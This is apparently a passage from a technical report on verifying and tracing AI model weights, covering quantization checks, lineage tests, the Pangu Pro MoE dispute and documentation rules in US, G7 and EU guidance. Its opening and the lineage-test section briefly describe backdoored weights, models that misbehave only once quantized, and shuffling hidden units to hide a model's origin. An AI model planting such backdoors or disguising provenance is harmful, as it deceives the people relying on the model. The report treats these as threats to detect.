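A matching hash confirms that a quantized copy was made from the stated inputs, but, as with a replayed training run, it does not show that those inputs were harmless. If the original weights contain a backdoor, an honest copy will probably contain it too. Researchers have also prepared full-precision models that behave normally until someone quantizes them, and in both cases the copy would pass the check.

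The publisher could also choose a harmful calibration file. The file's hash would identify which one was used, but someone would still have to examine it. The chat template needs a separate check because Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in their trial. The hospital could compare the template with the one in the original developer's signed release.

If a checker does not know the environment, a mismatch could come from tampering or harmless rounding. Liu and Tsai tried to tell the two apart statistically but found that their tests could miss some deliberate changes, so they recommend relying on exact matches.

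Checking random parts of a quantized file, like checking random training steps, can easily miss a small number of false ones. A seven-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 of them are false, a checker has to examine about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one, so it is simpler to repeat the whole quantization.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever makes a quantized copy should sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent rebuilders, like those who check Debian's packages, would repeat the quantization and record their results in a public log. The hospital could then consult the log without quantizing anything itself. None of the signing and attestation specifications that Liu and Tsai examined, including Sharif's draft, requires publishers to record the calibration file as an input or to describe the environment well enough for someone else to recreate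 it. The check also depends on the publisher naming the original model. Otherwise, an investigator first has to work out which model the copy came from.

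## Tracing which model another was made from

An investigator can identify the model that another was made from by checking the publisher's declaration or, if that is missing or wrong, by examining the weights. When someone finds a flaw in one model, they can use this lineage to find which other models need checking.

### How models descend from one another

Developers can derive a model by fine-tuning an existing one or merging several, often by averaging their weights. They can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model without changing the original file, so users need both files. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs and may share no weights with the teacher.

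Suppose the hospital now runs a model called Ward, which belongs to this invented family.

| Model | Made from | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Random starting weights | Pretraining |
| Clinic | Base | Fine-tuning on clinic letters |
| Lab | Base | Fine-tuning on laboratory reports |
| Ward | Clinic and Lab | Averaging their weights |
| Ward-mini | Ward | Quantization |
| Pupil | Random starting weights | Distillation from Ward's answers |

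*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) describes such a family as a directed graph. An arrow runs from each parent to every model made by changing its weights, and a merged model such as Ward has two incoming arrows.

An investigator traces a flaw by following the arrows forward. Planted text in Base's pretraining data could affect Clinic, Lab, Ward and Ward-mini. A fault in Lab's training examples could affect Ward and Ward-mini but not Clinic. Averaging might weaken the fault, and the hospital would have to test Ward to find out. Pupil has no arrow from Ward because it shares none of Ward's weights, but it may have learned the fault from Ward's answers.

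Licence duties also pass from a model to the models derived from it. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the licence. If Base had this licence, the publishers of Clinic, Lab, Ward and Ward-mini would have to comply, and Ward's publisher would also have to meet any terms that Clinic's and Lab's publishers had added.

A recall is harder to carry out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can withdraw a model it runs for others but has no reliable way to stop people using copies they have downloaded. Lab's publisher could only warn the people downstream, and it would need the graph to find them.

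### What uploaders declare

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent in a base-model field and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these entries to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. The tree for one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models contains 147 models across five generations. The IBM model's 18 children are five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes have descendants.

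Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the more than 1.5 million models then on Hugging Face had a declared parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share of derived models whose parent is undeclared is unknown.

The two studies also differ on how many models have a model card. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, whereas Horwitz and colleagues report in one place that over 50% of models lack a card and in another that over 60% lack one. A parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated.

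Both studies take the uploaders' entries as given, so they measure how often people name a parent but not whether it is the right one. An uploader may name a distant ancestor instead of the immediate parent, and Liu and Tsai had to allow for this with quantized copies.

A parent model's licence conditions can easily get lost in its children's licence entries. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent-child links and found that the child had a different licence from its parent in 15% of them, or about 48,000. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use. Some licence changes are lawful, for example when a company releases its own fine-tune under new terms. But someone who checks only the child's licence may miss the parent's conditions.

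### Why a fine-tuned model resembles its parent

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared parts of Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, with the same parts of other models of similar size. On a scale where 100% means a perfect match, eight models derived from Llama 2 scored between 96.8% and 99.99%, while eight independently trained models all scored below 1%.

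A fine-tuned model also keeps its parent's ordering of hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, which are small parallel calculations whose results the layer combines. A developer can shuffle the units, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers, so there is no reason to expect unit 500 in one model to resemble unit 500 in another that was trained separately. In a fine-tuned model, though, unit 500 is a slightly altered version of the parent's unit 500.

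### A statistical test for shared descent

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this numbering to test whether two models started from independent random weights. They measure how close the models are, then shuffle one model's hidden units many times, measuring again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order should make them no closer than a random one does.

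In this invented case, each model has four hidden units with one weight each.

| Hidden unit | Base | Suspect A | Suspect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The squared differences from Base add up to 0.04 for A and 2.88 for B. Base's four units can be arranged in 24 orders, and the p-value is the share of those orders that are at least as close to the suspect as the original order is. For A, only the original order qualifies, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04. For B, 12 orders qualify, so p = 0.5.

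An unrelated model would get a p-value as low as A's about once in 24 tries. This doesn't mean there is a 4% chance that A is unrelated, because that chance also depends on how likely a connection was before the test.

The units in a real model can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all, so the researchers used 99 random shuffles, which limits the p-value to 0.01 or higher. A faster version, which can produce much smaller p-values, pairs each unit with the most similar one in the other model and checks whether paired units have the same number in both models.

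Zhu and colleagues ran these tests on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to pretrain its ancestor Llama 2.

The researchers also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random weights, and compared them with four tests at each of four points. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

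A low p-value shows that two models share descent, but not which, if either, was made from the other. Clinic and Lab would get a low p-value because both come from Base, although neither is the other's parent.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple tests by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test around two sets of weights, called gate and up weights, that feed each hidden unit in many language models. Shuffling one set without shuffling the other in the same way apparently changes the model's answers. The test pairs up the two models' hidden units by their gate weights, pairs them up again by their up weights, and checks whether the pairings agree.

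This test also works on models with different architectures, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models. It does not guarantee exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values for unrelated models should be. The researchers then went through one model's 32 layers, replacing the feed-forward part (which contains the hidden units) of each in turn with a newly trained version, and the test detected the relationship every time.

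### Recovering a family tree from weights

Casper and colleagues note that researchers have also reconstructed family trees from weights alone. A simple way is to measure the distance between each pair of models, then link them all so that the total length of the links is as short as possible.

Suppose Clinic is 6 units from Base, Lab is 8 units from Base, and the two fine-tunes changed the weights in unrelated directions. Clinic and Lab are then 10 units apart, since 6² + 8² = 10². The shortest set of links connecting all three models joins Base to Clinic and Base to Lab, which matches how the models were made.

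The method fails when Ward is added. As the average of Clinic and Lab, Ward lies exactly 5 units from each of them and from Base. The shortest set of links now joins all three models to Ward, so the merged model looks like the centre of the family.

Even correct links between models do not show which model came first. Laufer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with larger weights tended to be higher in the tree, but this may not hold for a given pair. Upload dates help, but a developer may publish a model long after training it, and Hugging Face lists 2 March 2022 as the creation date for every model created before then.

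### Error rates and difficult cases

Zeng and colleagues compared several methods on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The table gives the share of related pairs each method detected while wrongly linking at most 1% of the unrelated pairs. AWM, their own method, lines up the two models' internal numbering before comparing their attention weights. HuRef compares products of weight matrices, the weight-spread method compares how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, and REEF compares the models' internal signals as they process text.

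| Change to the parent | AWM | HuRef | Weight spread | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heavy further pretraining | 100% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Upcycling to a mixture of experts | 100% | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Pruning (removing parts of the model) | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| All 60 pairs | 100% | 87% | 75% | 30% |

In upcycling, a developer copies parts of an ordinary model into several "experts" and continues training. AWM still recognised which model another was made from after further pretraining, including one run of 5.5 trillion tokens.

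AWM's perfect score comes from a small sample, with only ten related pairs for each kind of change. AWM raised no false alarms on the 90 unrelated pairs, but even if those pairs were independent, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. The uncertainty is greater because the pairs come from only 20 models and so are not independent.

The false-alarm rate matters most in a search of a whole platform. Comparing one suspect with 1.86 million models at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 18,600 false matches. AWM takes up to 30 seconds per comparison on one GPU, so the search could also take up to about 21 months. It is more practical to test a suspect against a few dozen popular base models and to require a p-value far below 0.01.

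Casper and colleagues list merged models, distillation and deliberate disguise as unsolved problems. A weight test may well detect that Ward is related to Clinic, but it is harder to work out how much each parent contributed. If an investigator already suspects both parents and has their files, a better check is to average the parents' weights again and compare the result with Ward.

These tests, by design, do not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if the two started from separate random weights, so a correct test would find no link between Pupil and Ward.

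Models can also resemble each other without sharing weights. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* identified the models in a catalogue most similar to NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 14.9% of the whole catalogue. By one of the paper's two measures, they made up 28.1% of the close neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen weights, and 20.4% of the close neighbours of Nemotron models that NVIDIA had trained itself. Cisco cautions that shared data, tokenizers or teacher models can produce such similarities.

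An investigator who can only query a model can compare its outputs but not its weights. Zhu and colleagues found that comparing predicted probabilities was unreliable. Code Llama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two unrelated models did. Zeng and colleagues add that output-based methods often fail after fine-tuning or even a change to the system prompt.

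Newer methods may do better. *SeedPrints* reports that a model's random starting weights leave a faint bias in its predictions that remains detectable throughout training.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that it said it had trained from scratch. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

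In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) used the weight-spread method. They measured spread as the standard deviation of each of four kinds of attention matrix in every layer. This gave each model four series of numbers, which they compared with those of other models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The models' feed-forward layers also showed similar patterns.

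The accusers also pointed to Huawei's published code, which contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying that it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Zhang, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, 2025). That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse Qwen's code and still train new weights.

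The correlation is harder to interpret. The method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number, and two series of these numbers that both rise with depth will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated. For example, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes models of different sizes.

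In a later comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the method detected eight of ten upcycled models but only three of ten after heavy further pretraining. Yoon and colleagues' theory about Pangu involves both upcycling and heavy further pretraining, because Huawei reported training the model on 13 trillion tokens. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested the method on over 110 pairs of models in *Who Built This Model?*. It gave high scores to models that shared a base, but its scores for unrelated models overlapped with those for models from the same series.

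The figure of 0.927 is therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of copying, and there is no sound way to convert it into a probability. Pangu also uses a different tokenizer from Qwen's. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had randomly initialized the weights for unmatched tokens, but offered no direct evidence.

The accusers' identity also remained unclear. According to zhangxinyue, the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub but was still available in a web archive.

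Matching individual hidden units or attention weights would provide stronger evidence, and outsiders can do this because both companies published their weights. The 150 pairs in Zeng and colleagues' study do not include the pair of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

### What a record made during training would have settled

Huawei could have answered the accusation much more convincingly with a signed record from the time of training. Before training began, it could have hashed the starting weights, signed the hash and entered it in a public log. It could later have released the random seed and the program that generated those weights, so that anyone could recreate them and check their hash against the log. The hashes could not have matched if the starting weights had been Qwen's.

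The record would also have to connect that file to the released model. Otherwise, Huawei could have logged random weights and trained from a different file. Regular checkpoints with logged hashes would let an auditor replay selected steps, subject to the limits of sampling and rounding. The auditor could also run a weight test on an early checkpoint, where any trace of Qwen would be much clearer than after training on 13 trillion tokens.

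If Huawei did start from Qwen, an accurate record would have included the hash of Qwen's published weights, and the dispute would have been about credit and licence terms instead of ancestry. Whether or not it did, the record would also need to list any training text written by other models to show whether Pangu had learned from Qwen's answers.

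## What current guidance and law ask developers to record

US guidance, a G7 list and EU law all ask developers to record how they made a model, the kind of evidence missing from the dispute over Pangu. None lists every detail needed to repeat a training run, such as random seeds, restarts and skipped batches.

### NIST's tasks for weights and training records

Booth and colleagues rate each task in NIST's AI profile as high, medium or low priority and expect organisations to adjust the ratings. Four of the tasks deal with model weights and related records.

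| Task | Priority | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| PS.1.3 | High | Keep weights apart from training data, limit access, monitor for changes, and add protections such as hashes, signatures or approval by several people |
| PS.2.1 | Medium | Provide hashes or signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, and sign changes to the model |
| PS.3.1 | Low | Archive each release, document the entire training process and explain the choice of model |
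| PS.3.2 | Medium | Track the provenance of the model, its components and its derivatives, including the training libraries, frameworks and pipelines |

PS.3.1 is the only one of these tasks that covers all of training. Booth and colleagues give data preprocessing and model architecture as examples of what to document. They describe low-priority tasks as beneficial but generally no more important than most others.

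That rating makes sense if the main danger is theft or tampering, since documentation prevents neither. But developers can't correct every omission later. The hospital's supplier can sign its weights a day late, but if nobody writes down that an engineer skipped a batch, it may never be able to repeat the run. Training records therefore deserve a higher priority than NIST gives them when the goal is to trace and replay models.

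Developers who follow the high-priority tasks will already have some of this material. In PO.5.1, for example, Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring training activity and changes to stored models, and a developer could keep the monitoring logs as part of a run's history. In PO.1.1, they recommend choosing architectures and training techniques with reproducibility in mind, but do not say whether this means identical weights or only similar performance.

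PS.3.2 is hard to follow in full for anyone who publishes open weights. The publisher can track its own quantized copies but not every fine-tune made by others, since most models on Hugging Face have no declared parent. PS.3.2 also only recommends that developers consider disclosing where their training data came from, so the supplier could follow it and still tell the hospital nothing about the data.

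### The G7's elements for an AI inventory

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which extends such lists to models and datasets. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. Its elements are voluntary and add to the general ones for software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the latest version of the general elements in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

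The G7 group sorts 50 elements into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its parts and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, properties and training |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The data used throughout a model's life, including for testing |
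| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware the system needs to run |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and measures such as uptime |

The model and dataset clusters contain the elements that matter most for tracing weights. The supplier's inventory for the hospital's model might include these entries.

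| Element | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and timestamp | Version 1.0, 12 March 2026 |
| Model identifier | The commit ID of the model's repository |
| Model producer | The supplier, and the company that pretrained the open model |
| Model hash value and algorithm | The hash of the weights, computed with SHA-256 |
| Model description | Fine-tuned from the open model; one known quantized copy; known weaknesses |
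| Model properties | Architecture, number of weights and training settings |
| Model training properties | A link to a page describing training on example summaries, then reinforcement learning |
| Dataset identifier and hash | The address and hash of the clinic letters |
| Dataset provenance | Who supplied the letters, how the supplier cleaned and labelled them, and how it made any synthetic text |
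| Dataset dependency relationship | The filtering and labelling tools, and any dataset from which this one derives |

With these entries, the hospital could find out from its file whether the model descends from one with a known flaw. The description also covers models used for distillation, so the inventory can record a teacher model that comparing weights would not reveal.

Some of the definitions are loose. The group allows the model hash to cover the weights, the model file or another related artifact, so two suppliers could record hashes of different things in the same element. Lineage belongs in the model description, which is mostly free text and may be hard to search by program. A careful supplier could also use the separate element for relationships between components to record that one component largely derives from another.

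The training entry covers only techniques, so the supplier could correctly enter "reinforcement learning" without mentioning that the run restarted from step 250 or averaged two branches. The infrastructure cluster covers the machines that run the finished system, so the supplier can leave out the chips used for training.

The inventory's author must also state whether it describes the software before, during or after the build. The group defines a build as compiling source code or otherwise making it executable, which does not really fit training. The label could therefore be unclear on an inventory made from a training script or from the finished weights.

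The group considered including an element for how much an AI system decides or does by itself, which would help estimate the damage if someone compromised the system. It left the element out because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules.

### The same fields in CycloneDX and SPDX

Suppliers usually exchange inventories in one of two open formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2025), requires at least CycloneDX 1.6 or SPDX 3.0.1 in its technical guideline on software bills of materials. Both versions can describe models and datasets, but they arrange the information differently.

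| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of the type "machine-learning-model" | An AI package |
| Hash | A list of hashes for the component | An integrity entry for the package |
| Parent model | An ancestor in the component's pedigree | A "descendant of" relationship between two packages |
| Training data | Data components, which the model card can reference | A dataset package with a "trained on" relationship |
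| Training method | A model card field for the type of learning | Fields for settings and a free-text account of training |
| Steps of the process | An optional section describing workflows | An optional build record |

SPDX relies more on links between separate entries, which suits searching through a family of models. CycloneDX puts more of the information in the model's own entry, which is easier to read for a single product. CycloneDX's fields also leave room for interpretation. In GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's draft mapping of earlier BSI proposals to CycloneDX, the details of how a model was made can go in either the model card or a list of general properties, so two tools could record them in different places and fail to find each other's entries.

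SPDX also has a field for whether a system can act without human involvement, an element that the G7 group left out.

### Whether the G7 list is a minimum

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that the formats are more developed than any agreement on what to put in them. Friedman previously led the US government's work on SBOMs. The paper notes that the 2021 US list for ordinary software set a baseline, whereas the G7 group calls its elements "not mandatory". It also describes elements such as "security controls" as too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently.

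Dmitry Raidman, whose company makes inventory software, estimated in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’* that the G7 list covers 80 to 90% of what is needed. He called it a clear baseline but thought it covered too little of what a system does while running.

Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter basic list, which for models includes the name, version, identifiers, integrity reference (a hash or equivalent), licence, supplier, original developer and lineage. They expect lineage to be hard to record after extensive retraining or after merging, as with Ward.

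Friedman and Leiserson treat the history of a dataset as even harder to record. A buyer can usually name the company that supplied the data, but may not be able to find out where that company got it or how earlier owners filtered it. A large collection of documents that keeps changing can also be awkward to hash. Friedman and Leiserson therefore put data origin, lineage and processing history in a separate group that needs more work before companies can automate it.

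Secrecy is another obstacle. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information is often missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields for it and have suppliers mark what is missing.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some documentation. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment or medical devices.

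*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a standard form that developers of general-purpose models can use to document them, and links it to Article 53 and Annexes XI and XII of the EU AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but complying with the Act is mandatory. Signatories agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market.

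The *Model Documentation Form* has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash if the developer distributes the files, and another for any earlier general-purpose models the model was built from. Developers also describe the main stages of training and explain their key design choices. These entries would help settle a dispute about the model's ancestry, but they are not detailed enough for someone to reproduce the training run.

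Much of this is not made public. Developers must give companies that build on the model the information intended for them without being asked. Authorities get the rest only if the EU's AI Office requests it and states its legal basis and purpose. In the text given in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Annex XI, for authorities, includes the training process and the reasons for design choices. Annex XII, for companies building on the model, includes the type and provenance of the data but not the training process.

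The hospital's supplier might not even receive the Annex XII information. The Act exempts developers from both sets of documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers who qualify must still publish the summary of training data.

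Annex IV requires more detailed records for high-risk systems. Providers must identify the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, describe any pretrained models they used and how they modified them, and document the training methods and the provenance of the data. They must also describe planned changes and keep signed, dated test reports. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the G7 inventory overlaps with these duties and could help companies meet some of them. Annex IV does not specifically require a hash of the weights.

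These rules start at different times, partly because the EU postponed some of them in July 2026.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Documentation for new general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Documentation for general-purpose models already on the market in August 2025 | From August 2027 |
| Annex IV documentation for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
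| Annex IV documentation for high-risk systems in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives the enforcement years for general-purpose models, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some duties for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. A medical device maker may therefore face somewhat different documentation rules by 2028.

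### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

US rules on software inventories are mostly voluntary, and the federal government loosened its own in January 2026, when the White House budget office withdrew memoranda that had required software suppliers to attest to their security practices. Each agency now decides what to ask for based on risk, as Morgan Lewis explains.

Medical devices are an exception. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies seeking approval for a "cyber device" to submit an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is inadequate. Section 524B does not mention weights or training data, so a company could list its training framework or inference engine without describing how it trained the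 model.

Under section 515C of the same Act, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan, such as retraining the model, without a new application. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates.

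Suppose a company sells a model that marks possible fractures on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining twice a year on new images from the same types of scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set. Under the plan, the company could release a version that finds 96%. A version that also detected tumours would normally need a new application.

To show that it followed the plan, the company needs a record that connects each version to its training images, retraining procedure and test results. It has to document the changes under its quality system. US device-identification rules also require stand-alone software to show its version number. The company should also record a hash of each version's weights, since the version number could stay the same when the weights change.

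This approach does not require exact reproduction, because the FDA can judge whether a retrained model stays within agreed limits even if another training run would give different weights. As with behavioural reproduction, though, the result depends on the tests. A version could pass the fixed test set but do worse on patients who are poorly represented in it.

### How much developers disclose

Public documentation remains incomplete, and some companies now publish less than they did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

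The drop in the average is only a rough measure of the change in practice, because the researchers also revised their questions and added companies. The index measures only what companies disclose, not the quality of their private records. The range from 14 to 95 is more informative, since it shows that a company can answer most of the questions if it chooses to.

Liu and Tsai found that gaps are also common in the model cards for quantized copies. Completeness is harder to measure for full AI inventories, because companies have not agreed on which fields these must contain. A tool that checks for all 50 G7 elements would give the same file a different score from one that checks only Friedman and Leiserson's shorter list.

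### What an inventory can prove

A filled-in field may also be wrong. In CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that the minimum elements create visibility but "do not create assurance". They record what the supplier claims. The buyer still has to find out whether the supplier disclosed every component and used every dataset lawfully, and whether the inventory still matches the system after an update.

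Friedman and Leiserson accept that an inventory alone does not make anyone much safer, and the G7 group calls for connecting inventories to vulnerability scanners. Friedman and Leiserson favor inventories partly because they save time. When researchers find a flaw in a dataset or model, a buyer with an inventory can immediately search it for that dataset or model instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for answers.

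They also argue that a written claim has legal force. If a contract requires an accurate inventory and the buyer finds an undeclared component, the supplier may have broken the contract, and the buyer does not have to prove that the component caused harm. This gives suppliers a reason to check their records before signing.

The legal argument is strongest where the buyer can detect a false entry. The hospital can check a declared hash, and often a declared parent model, for itself. It has no comparable test for an undeclared dataset, which it would probably discover only if a former employee, a court or an auditor produced the training logs.

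## Stating what is covered and what is not

In guidance by Booth and colleagues, NIST asks developers to document the artifacts that secure practices do not cover, but it prescribes no format. A supplier can build one from existing conventions for software inventories and a former US rule on federal software purchases. Later in this section, an example coverage statement for an invented hospital model combines the two. NIST has not endorsed the example.

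### Unknown and withheld information

A blank field in an inventory is ambiguous. There may be nothing to list, or the supplier may not know the answer, may never have looked for it, or may not want to share it.

In the inventory guidance of 29 July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies ask SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. The 2021 edition had a single element called "Known Unknowns", which organisations found ambiguous. The difference matters to a buyer because a supplier may agree to share withheld information under a confidentiality agreement, but cannot share information it never had.

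CISA also asks SBOM authors to give recipients a way to ask about redacted security information. A buyer may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks authors to write "unknown" if a model's producer gives no version, or if they cannot access the file to hash it. It has no separate rule for withheld information, but a supplier that also follows the general list for software should distinguish withheld information from unknown information.

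### Complete and incomplete lists

An inventory can have every field filled in and still omit whole components. CycloneDX's *Component Compositions* explains how authors can state whether an inventory is complete. In its example, an application uses three libraries, and the author marks both the list of components and the links between them as complete.

MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Enum::AggregateType*, a manual page for software that writes CycloneDX files, defines the possible values. The last column shows how each one applies to a list of training datasets.

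| Value | Meaning | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The author knows of no other items | A dataset missing from the list was probably not used |
| Incomplete | Other items exist | A missing dataset may have been used |
| Incomplete, first-party only | The list covers only the author's own items | Data from outside sources is missing |
| Incomplete, third-party only | The list covers only items from others | The author's own data is missing |
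| Unknown | The author usually tried to list everything but cannot tell whether it succeeded | A missing dataset may have been used |
| Not specified | The author makes no statement | Nothing |

According to CISA, if an SBOM does not list a component with a newly reported flaw, the buyer should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. That conclusion is sound only if the list is complete. If another company pretrained the model, few suppliers could honestly call their list of pretraining datasets complete.

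SPDX (2024) distinguishes "none" from "no assertion". A supplier that enters "none" for the datasets used in fine-tuning is claiming that no datasets were used. "No assertion" makes no claim, and SPDX allows it when the author tried and failed to find out, never tried, or chose not to tell. Because "no assertion" covers both unknown and withheld information, which CISA wants authors to separate, a supplier that enters it should add a comment giving the reason.

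In OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, a beta version of the specification, a licence entry of "no assertion" counts as a "known unknown", but readers can assume nothing from a missing entry.

### A plan with dates

The US government once had a procedure for suppliers that could not meet every security requirement. In *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (memorandum M-22-18), Young (2022), then director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told federal agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed set practices from NIST's guidance.

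A producer that could not attest to a practice had to:

- identify the practice;
- document what it was doing to reduce the resulting risk;
- provide a plan of action and milestones, meaning a list of steps with dates.

An agency could still use the software if it found these documents satisfactory. Neither the agency nor the producer could post them publicly. *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (Young, 2023) also required the agency to ask OMB for an extension and include the producer's plan, or else stop using the software.

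Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026, calling the processes they imposed "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still use the attestation form, and they may write contracts that require an SBOM.

The EU has a narrower rule, which applies to the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 must state and justify any gaps in its summary if it cannot find some of the information or would need disproportionate effort to retrieve it. A company that modifies another developer's model and so becomes the provider of a new one describes only the data it added and refers to the original summary.

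The American procedure is the better template for most of a coverage statement because it paired each gap with a remedy and a date. The European rule adds a reason for each gap, which helps a buyer judge whether the supplier could have avoided the gap.

### A scale of evidence

The statement also needs to show how strong the evidence is for each artifact. The scale below uses six levels.

| Level | What the supplier has | Question it answers |
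|---|---|---|
| Named only | A name without an exact version | What does the supplier believe it used? |
| Hashed | A hash of the exact files | Is this the same file? |
| Signed | A named party's signature on the hash | Who vouches for the file? |
| Provenance attested | A signed statement of the inputs and steps, from the system that made the artifact | How did that system make it? |
| Behaviourally reproduced | A repeat of the process with similar test results | Does the recipe give a similar model? |
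| Replayed bit for bit | A repeat of the process with the same hash | Does the recipe give exactly this file? |

The lowest level has a precedent in a SLSA draft for grading the outside components a build uses. The draft's first level, "Inventoried", requires a record of each component's identity.

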